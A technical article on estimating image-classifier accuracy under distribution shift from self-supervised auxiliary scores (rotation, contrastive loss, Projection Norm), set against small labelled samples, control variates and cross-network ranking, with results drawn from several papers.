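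A line was fitted for each estimator on ordinary corrupted images and then applied to the attacked ones. The table gives accuracies, converted from the original error rates.

| Limit ε | True accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Average thresholded confidence (%) | Projection Norm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 95.5 | 94.8 |
| 0.25 | 68.6 | 80.7 | 85.4 | 92.8 |
| 0.5 | 33.0 | 82.6 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
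| 1 | 4.0 | 100.3 | 98.7 | 68.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 106.2 | 102.2 | 73.6 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 106.5 | 102.4 | 71.9 |

The strongest attacks left the classifier wrong on every image and so confident that two of the accuracy estimates exceeded 100%. Weaker attacks can be more misleading. At ε = 0.5, average confidence put accuracy at a believable 82.6%, almost 50 points too high. Yu and colleagues emphasise that Projection Norm was the only method to give a non-trivial estimate under strong attacks, but it was still off by 72 points at ε = 8 and was the worst of the three methods at ε = 0.25.

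They left rotation out of this test, although they had used it as a baseline on corrupted images. Rotation could fail in much the same way. The attack changes the backbone's features so that the class head misclassifies the image, and many such changes can leave the rotation head unaffected. The attack is also designed for the upright image, while three of the four copies in rotation scoring are turned, so the altered pixels may have less effect on the network in those three.

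The attack may also disrupt the features so much that both heads fail, in which case high rotation loss would be a useful warning. Scoring the attacked images with a jointly trained network would test this. Even a good result would apply only to attackers who ignore the rotation head. An attacker who knew about the score could search for changes that mislead the classifier while keeping the rotation loss low.

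### Three sources of error

*Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* has a formula that shows what an auxiliary error rate leaves out. It treats a self-supervised task as a way to teach a network some assumption about labels, such as "turning a picture doesn't change its class". The formula uses three error rates:

- U is the share of inputs on which the model fails to satisfy the assumption.
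- V is the share of the remaining inputs whose true labels violate the assumption. A turned 6 can become a 9, for example.
- W is the share of the inputs still left on which the model's prediction is wrong anyway. A model that calls every picture a cat satisfies the assumption about turning perfectly.

An input avoids all three problems with probability (1 − U)(1 − V)(1 − W), and the prediction is then correct. This gives

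target error ≤ 1 − (1 − U)(1 − V)(1 − W).

With U = 5%, V = 5% and W = 20%, the limit is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 28%, although the error on the self-supervised task is only 5%. If a shift raises W to 50%, the limit rises to 55%, while the self-supervised error stays at 5%.

Measuring V and W requires true labels, which the paper replaces with the predictions of a model trained on as few as five labelled examples per class. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose of choosing a self-supervised task before the main training starts. It is less useful for detecting a failure under shift, because a model trained on the old data could make the same mistakes as the classifier.

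In its main experiment, the paper compared estimated and actual performance across 115 self-supervised tasks on CIFAR-10. With self-supervised pretraining followed by fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.820 using all three factors (U, V and W), 0.808 using only V and W, and 0.224 using only U. When the two tasks were trained together, the correlation using only U was 0.192. Both U-only correlations are below 0.226, the paper's threshold for significance.

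These results don't contradict the high correlations for rotation, because they come from comparing many training tasks rather than many test sets for one network. The rotation task here also differs from the one Deng and colleagues used, since it trains the network to give the same answer for rotated copies of an image instead of predicting the angle.

For rotation prediction, a similar calculation gives a lower bound of sp on the classifier's accuracy, where s is the share of images that the rotation head gets right and p is the classifier's accuracy on those images. Only s can be measured without labels, so the proxy misses a failure when p falls and s stays the same.

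### When lowering the auxiliary loss hurts the classifier

Test-time training gives more direct evidence, because it deliberately lowers the auxiliary loss on the new images. *TTT++* (Liu, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can hurt the classifier, so low auxiliary error does not guarantee good features for classification.

Liu and colleagues' first experiment uses points arranged in two interlocking half-moons. The main task is to say which moon a point belongs to, and the auxiliary task is to say which side of a straight line between the moons it lies on. A small network with a shared encoder learned both tasks with over 99% accuracy. They then moved and rotated all the points in 150 different ways and continued training on the auxiliary task alone. This worked well after mild shifts but much less well after large ones. After one large shift, the extra training moved the class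 boundary further from where it should have been.

They also derive a formula for the case where the encoder adapts so strongly to the auxiliary task that its features contain no other information about the class. It assumes that the network solved both tasks perfectly in training, that the label proportions stay the same, and that the features on the new data have the same distribution as before. For auxiliary answer t and class k, classification accuracy is then

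Σₜ P(t) Σₖ P(k|t)².

The squares arise because, among inputs with auxiliary answer t, the predicted class and the true class are independent, and each is k with probability P(k|t). With two classes, if each auxiliary answer makes one class 90% likely, accuracy is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.

Rotation is the worst case for this formula. The program chooses the angles without regard to class, so the angle doesn't help predict whether the image shows a truck or a dog. With ten equally common classes, every P(k|t) is 0.1 and accuracy is 10%, even if the network gets every angle right. Liu and colleagues' more general lower bound on accuracy, which doesn't assume the features have lost all other information, is 0% for rotation. Real networks usually retain far more information about classes, but the rotation score alone doesn't guarantee it.

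Adaptation reduced the average error on real images. The classification error on CIFAR-10-C was 29.1% without adaptation, 14.3% with rotation-based adaptation and 10.7% with contrastive adaptation. On VisDA-C, where a network trained on computer-generated images classifies photographs, contrastive adaptation reduced the error averaged over classes from 58.7% to 25.7%. But the error on cars rose from 30.6% to 37.0%. The contrastive loss may not be the cause, because updating only the network's normalisation statistics on the new images raised the error on cars to 55.3%.

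Liu and colleagues reduce the risk by storing the mean and covariance of the training features and penalising adaptation that moves the new features away from those statistics. In the moons example, accuracy rose from 50% to 93%. The method also uses only inputs, so it can't detect a change in the labels.

The benefit also depends on which auxiliary task the network learned. In *MT3* (2021), a network trained jointly with a loss similar to BYOL was 7.3% more accurate on corrupted images than the jointly trained rotation network of Sun and colleagues. But adapting it to the new images lowered its accuracy by 0.5% on average, and ten steps lowered it further, whereas the rotation network had gained 2.3% from ten steps. So a shared backbone doesn't ensure that classification and the auxiliary task improve together. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) recommends test-time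 training mainly where someone can design an auxiliary objective relevant to the main task.

### What a small labelled sample can do

The most reliable way to detect a failure that the auxiliary task misses is to label some of the new images. If an expert labels n images chosen at random from the test set, the share that the classifier gets right estimates its accuracy a with a standard error of about √(a(1 − a)/n), regardless of what the shift has changed.

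A small random sample of labels can estimate accuracy about as precisely as the published auxiliary estimates. The rotation estimates for the three COCO test sets had an RMSE of 2.68 points, at accuracies around 89%. Labelling about 137 random images per test set would give a standard error of the same size. The error of 3.74 points on CIFAR-10.1 corresponds to 75 labels, and the error of 12.42 points on USPS corresponds to 15. Comparing a single error with a standard error is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the auxiliary score saves at most an afternoon of labelling in these cases.

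Small labelled samples are also good for detecting large failures. In the bicycle example, the estimated accuracy was 94.8% and the true accuracy was 75.8%. With 50 labels, the standard error is about 6 points, so a 19-point gap would usually be obvious, and the person labelling the images would also notice the bicycles. The same number of labels would probably reveal a 20-point error like the one in the linear model.

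The sample has to be random, and the labels have to follow the new hospital's definitions. An expert who applies the training hospitals' definition of a tumour will not discover that the new hospital uses a different one. Patches from the same slide tend to be similar, so 200 patches spread over many patients give a more precise estimate than 200 from a few slides.

### Combining labels with the auxiliary score

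The auxiliary score can still make a labelled sample slightly more precise. By chance, the sample may contain more easy images than the whole test set does. The auxiliary score is available for every image, so comparing its average in the sample with its average over the test set gives some indication of this. The corrected estimate is

â = ḡ + b(ū_all − ū_lab),

where ḡ is the share of labelled images that the classifier gets right, ū_lab is the auxiliary score on those images, ū_all is the score on the whole test set, and b is a coefficient. Statisticians call this a control variate. Prediction-powered inference applies the same idea with a model's predictions as the cheap measurements.

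Suppose the classifier is right on 84% of 200 labelled images. The rotation score is 88% on these images and 91% on the whole test set, so the sample was probably a little harder than average. With b = 0.4, the corrected estimate is 84 + 0.4 × 3 = 85.2%.

If b is fixed in advance, this estimate is unbiased even when the auxiliary score is completely unrelated to accuracy. A random sample has the same expected auxiliary score as the whole test set, so the correction is zero on average. A poor choice of b makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Choosing b from the same labels introduces a small bias, which can be avoided by splitting the labelled images into two halves and using each half to choose b for the other.

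The gain depends on the correlation c between the two tasks across individual images, meaning how much more often the classifier is right on images that the network can orient. If the test set is much larger than the labelled sample, the best coefficient gives a standard error of

√(a(1 − a)(1 − c²)/n).

The table shows the results for an accuracy of 85% and 200 labels.

| Correlation c across images | Standard error (points) | Labels needed without the correction |
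|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1,053 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the correction helps only as much as 20 extra labels would. The correlation r across test sets can be far higher than c, because averaging over thousands of images removes most of the variation between images. In principle, r could be 1 even if c were 0, meaning that within each test set, getting an image's angle right was unrelated to getting its class right. The correction would then gain nothing.

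For the same reason, the slope of the calibration line is a poor choice for b. If c is 0.3 and the rotation score per image has a standard deviation of 0.25, the best b is about 0.43. Using the slope of 1.28 from the CIFAR-10 example would raise the standard error to 2.8 points, which is higher than it would be if we ignored the rotation score.

The classifier's confidence may be a better control variate than the rotation result, because it concerns the same prediction that the label checks and needs no second task. An evaluator can also use both, with a separate coefficient for each. How much rotation then adds depends on how often it identifies mistakes that confidence misses, which the evaluator can estimate from the labelled sample.

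## Using the score to compare classifiers

A hospital might want to know how accurate its classifier will be on a new set of images, or which of several classifiers would be most accurate on that set. The auxiliary score was designed for the first question. Its calibration line describes one classifier across many test sets, but choosing between classifiers means comparing different networks on the same test set. The network with the highest score may therefore not be the most accurate.

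### Five networks on one test set

Deng and colleagues report the classification accuracy and auxiliary-task accuracy of five jointly trained networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. The last column gives the correlation between the two accuracies across shifted test sets for each network.

| Network | Classification accuracy (%) | Rotation accuracy (%) | r across test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
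| VGG-11 | 92.53 | 91.32 | 0.990 |
| VGG-19 | 92.51 | 92.07 | 0.987 |
| ResNet-26 | 92.84 | 87.84 | 0.975 |
| ResNet-44 | 93.73 | 88.81 | 0.981 |
| DenseNet-40 | 94.75 | 91.28 | 0.981 |

Within each network, the correlation between rotation accuracy and classification accuracy is at least 0.975, but across the five networks it is −0.04. The network with the highest rotation accuracy, VGG-19, is the least accurate classifier of the five. Rotation accuracy ranks only three of the ten pairs of networks correctly.

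Five networks on one unshifted test set are weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about −0.89 to 0.87, and the result depends entirely on the two VGG networks; without them, r is 0.98. On CIFAR-100, r for the remaining three networks is 0.70, and ResNet-44 has the highest rotation accuracy although DenseNet-40 is 3 points more accurate at classification. The paper has no table comparing the networks' rotation and classification accuracy on a shifted test set, which a hospital would need.

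Still, there is no reason to expect different networks to share a calibration line. If classifier f has a line with slope w_f and intercept v_f, and classifier g has its own, their accuracies on the same test set differ by

a_f − a_g = (w_f s_f − w_g s_g) + (v_f − v_g),

where s_f and s_g are their auxiliary scores. The scores contain no information about the slopes and intercepts, which come only from labelled calibration sets.

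For example, the line through the chance levels and DenseNet-40's clean results has a slope of 1.28. Applied to the other networks, it gives an accuracy of 90.4% for ResNet-26 and 95.8% for VGG-19. This makes ResNet-26 look 5.4 points worse than VGG-19 when it is actually 0.3 points better, so each classifier needs its own line.

Separate lines allow two classifiers to be compared, but only imprecisely, because both estimates have errors. If each estimate is typically off by 3 points and the errors are independent, the estimated difference is typically off by 4.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the same unusual images affect both networks, the estimated difference is typically off by 1.9 points. The best and worst of the five networks above are only 2.2 points apart. In the 2023 competition, the gap between the two classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, as estimated from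 rotation, was off by at least 9.4 points.

Comparing two classifiers takes few labels, because only images on which they disagree can affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 10% of a large test set, labelling 100 randomly chosen disagreements estimates the difference with a standard error of at most 1 percentage point. Testing each classifier on its own random sample of 100 labelled images would give a standard error of about 4.2 points if both were 90% accurate.

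### Ranking networks by their frozen features

*SelfAugment* seems to contradict all this, since it found that rotation accuracy ranks networks in almost the same order as labelled evaluation does. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks with MoCo, a contrastive method that needs no labels, and varied how the images were altered and how long training lasted. They then froze each network and trained two single-layer heads on its features, one to predict rotations and one to predict classes from labels. They also trained jigsaw and colourisation heads in the same way. The table gives the rank correlation ρ between accuracy on each auxiliary task and classification accuracy.

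| Auxiliary task | CIFAR-10 (61 networks) | SVHN (61 networks) | ImageNet (43 networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.966 | 0.948 | 0.986 |
| Jigsaw | 0.919 | 0.904 | 0.881 |
| Colourisation | 0.612 | 0.806 | 0.627 |

Rotation accuracy on ImageNet predicted performance on other datasets better than labelled ImageNet accuracy did. For object detection on Pascal, ρ was 0.968 for rotation accuracy and 0.936 for labelled accuracy. The corresponding values were 0.988 and 0.952 for classifying COCO images, and 0.982 and 0.947 for recognising scenes from a few labelled examples.

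The main difference from the five networks above is how the backbone was trained. In joint training, the rotation loss shapes the backbone, so a network can develop features that help the rotation head but do little for the class head. In *SelfAugment*, the backbone was never trained on rotation. The researchers prefer a single-layer rotation head to a larger one because a single layer can use only the orientation information already in the features.

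The networks also had the same architecture. In a further test on CIFAR-10, the researchers compared three architectures, each with 15 ways of altering the images. The rank correlation was 0.914 for ResNet-18, 0.957 for ResNet-50 and 0.924 for a wider ResNet-50. The correlation of 0.921 across all three together is encouraging, but all three are ResNets, and most of the variation in accuracy may come from the alterations rather than the architecture. Correlating the accuracies of many architectures trained with the same alterations would be a better test.

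A high rank correlation across good and bad networks also doesn't guarantee the right choice among the best ones. On ImageNet, the network trained with the standard MoCo v2 alterations had a rotation accuracy of 76.7% and a classification accuracy of 64.2%. The network trained with the best automatically chosen alterations was about 3 points worse at rotation, at 73.6%, but slightly better at classification, at 64.4%.

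These comparisons concern the quality of features, and each new classification task came with labels and newly trained layers. A hospital's finished classifier has a fixed class head. Good features don't help if that head misclassifies the new images, so the *SelfAugment* correlations don't show which finished classifier would do best on shifted data.

### Networks trained only on an auxiliary task

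In the earlier *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer (2019) found that the ranking fails when the whole network learns the auxiliary task. They trained six convolutional architectures of various widths on ImageNet without labels, using one of four tasks for each network: predicting rotations, solving jigsaws, predicting the relative position of two patches, or matching altered copies of an image. They then froze each network and used labels to train a linear classifier on its features.

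Accuracy on the auxiliary task predicted classification accuracy well within one architecture, but not across architectures. The widest VGG-19 had the highest rotation accuracy of any model, yet a classifier trained on its features reached only 22.7%. The equally wide RevNet-50, a variant of ResNet-50 whose layers can be inverted, reached 53.7%. When trained with labels from the start, VGG-19 reached 75.0% and RevNet-50 74.4%, so the architectures alone don't explain the gap.

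The rotation accuracies in the plot by Kolesnikov and colleagues range from about 91% to 95%, while classification accuracy ranges from 14.6% to 53.7%. Such small differences in the auxiliary-task score are a poor basis for choosing a network.

In VGG-19, features from the middle layers gave better classification than features from the last layers. Kolesnikov and colleagues suggest that the later layers specialise in the auxiliary task and discard information it doesn't need. ResNets and RevNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so help preserve that information. In the published version of the paper, the researchers report that removing the skip connections from a ResNet confirmed this explanation.

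The same thing may have happened on a smaller scale in the networks of Deng and colleagues, where the VGGs again compared better with the others at rotation than at classification. Deng and colleagues also trained the backbone on the class labels, which should have kept it from discarding most of what the classifier needed. That could be why VGG-19 was only 2 points behind the best classifier instead of 31.

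*A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) compared ResNets with vision transformers and found that differences in classification performance came more from the backbone than from the type of self-supervised training. It also found that measures taken on the original data predict performance better for some kinds of shift than for others, so a ranking that holds for new categories may not hold for a new image style.

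### Equal contrastive loss, unequal accuracy

Contrastive scores are an even less reliable way to rank networks. When *SelfAugment* compared networks trained with one type of alteration each, the best classifier had neither the highest nor the lowest contrastive accuracy. Choosing alterations to minimise the contrastive loss gave a classification accuracy of 87.5% on CIFAR-10 and 86.0% on SVHN, compared with 89.1% and 89.2% for basic cropping and flipping. The researchers' explanation is that weak alterations make the copies easy to match without teaching the network anything useful.

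Training and scoring every network with the same alterations removes part of this problem, but Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that the rest remains. In their simplest example, each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and its class depends only on the first few entries. Altering an input multiplies all the other entries by a random number between 0 and 1. This seems ideal because it leaves the entries that determine the class unchanged.

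| Features | Contrastive loss | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible for classification | 4.939 | 100 |
| Useless for classification | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear network | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The first two rows are constructed solutions that both have the lowest possible loss, but one separates the classes perfectly and the other is no better than guessing. Among the three trained networks, the linear one has the highest loss and the best accuracy. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, changed accuracy by 15 points but barely changed the loss.

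The alterations shrink some entries but never change their signs, so the signs always show which input a copy came from. A flexible enough network can then match every copy while arranging the inputs in a way unrelated to their classes. The contrastive loss is just as low for that arrangement as for a useful one. A linear network isn't flexible enough to match the copies this way, so it has to learn features that happen to suit the classes.

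Saunshi and colleagues prove that this can happen when altered copies of different inputs never coincide and there are many more inputs than features. Any network's features can then be rearranged so that classification accuracy is close to chance, without raising the contrastive loss. Real images seem to come close to meeting the first condition. For each CIFAR-10 class, Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 5,000 images an altered copy came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. This is also a problem for the theory behind *CAME*, which requires altered copies of different images to overlap.

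On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network built from simple fully connected layers). With SimCLR's full set of alterations, networks with similar contrastive losses had similar classification accuracy. With weaker alterations, accuracy differed between architectures even when their losses were similar, and the difference was greatest when they added a few pixels to each image that worked like a serial number. The transformer and the MLP-Mixer then had much lower contrastive losses than the ResNet but classified at close to chance, while the ResNet didn't use the added pixels and still classified well. Overfitting doesn't explain these results, because the networks were tested on images they hadn't seen in training. A patient number printed on every radiograph might have a similar effect.

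In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) followed with a theory that takes the architecture into account. They show that a network with limited capacity finds groupings of the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. Two architectures can therefore learn different groupings from the same images, and perhaps only one of these matches the classes.

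The auxiliary error is only one of three error rates in the formula from *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task*, so two networks with the same auxiliary error can have very different classification errors.

### After retraining

A calibration line no longer applies once the classifier is retrained, even if the architecture is the same. In *CAME*, the line for the jointly trained network would give the fine-tuned network an estimated accuracy of 85% on CIFAR-10.1, but its true accuracy was 61%.

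Refitting the line takes computation but no new labels, as long as the developer has kept the calibration sets and can score the retrained network on them. If the developer has added the seed images to the training data, which is tempting when labels are scarce, they will need a new seed set. Training on the calibration transformations can also make the calibration sets less informative. A network trained on blurred images may handle blur well without handling a new hospital's scanner any better, so its accuracy on blurred calibration sets would be a weaker guide to its accuracy on that scanner's images.

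Test-time training needs the same care, since a line fitted before the extra training steps doesn't apply to scores measured after them.

Raising the score by giving the auxiliary loss more weight, training longer on it or keeping the highest-scoring checkpoint doesn't necessarily make the classifier more accurate. Saunshi and colleagues found that lowering the contrastive loss further can make classification worse. Suppose that extra rotation training raises rotation accuracy on a hospital's images from 80% to 85% but leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged. If the old line has a slope of 1.28, its predicted classification accuracy would rise by 6.4 points. Refitting the line would probably remove most of this error, because the labelled calibration sets would also have higher rotation scores without higher classification accuracy.
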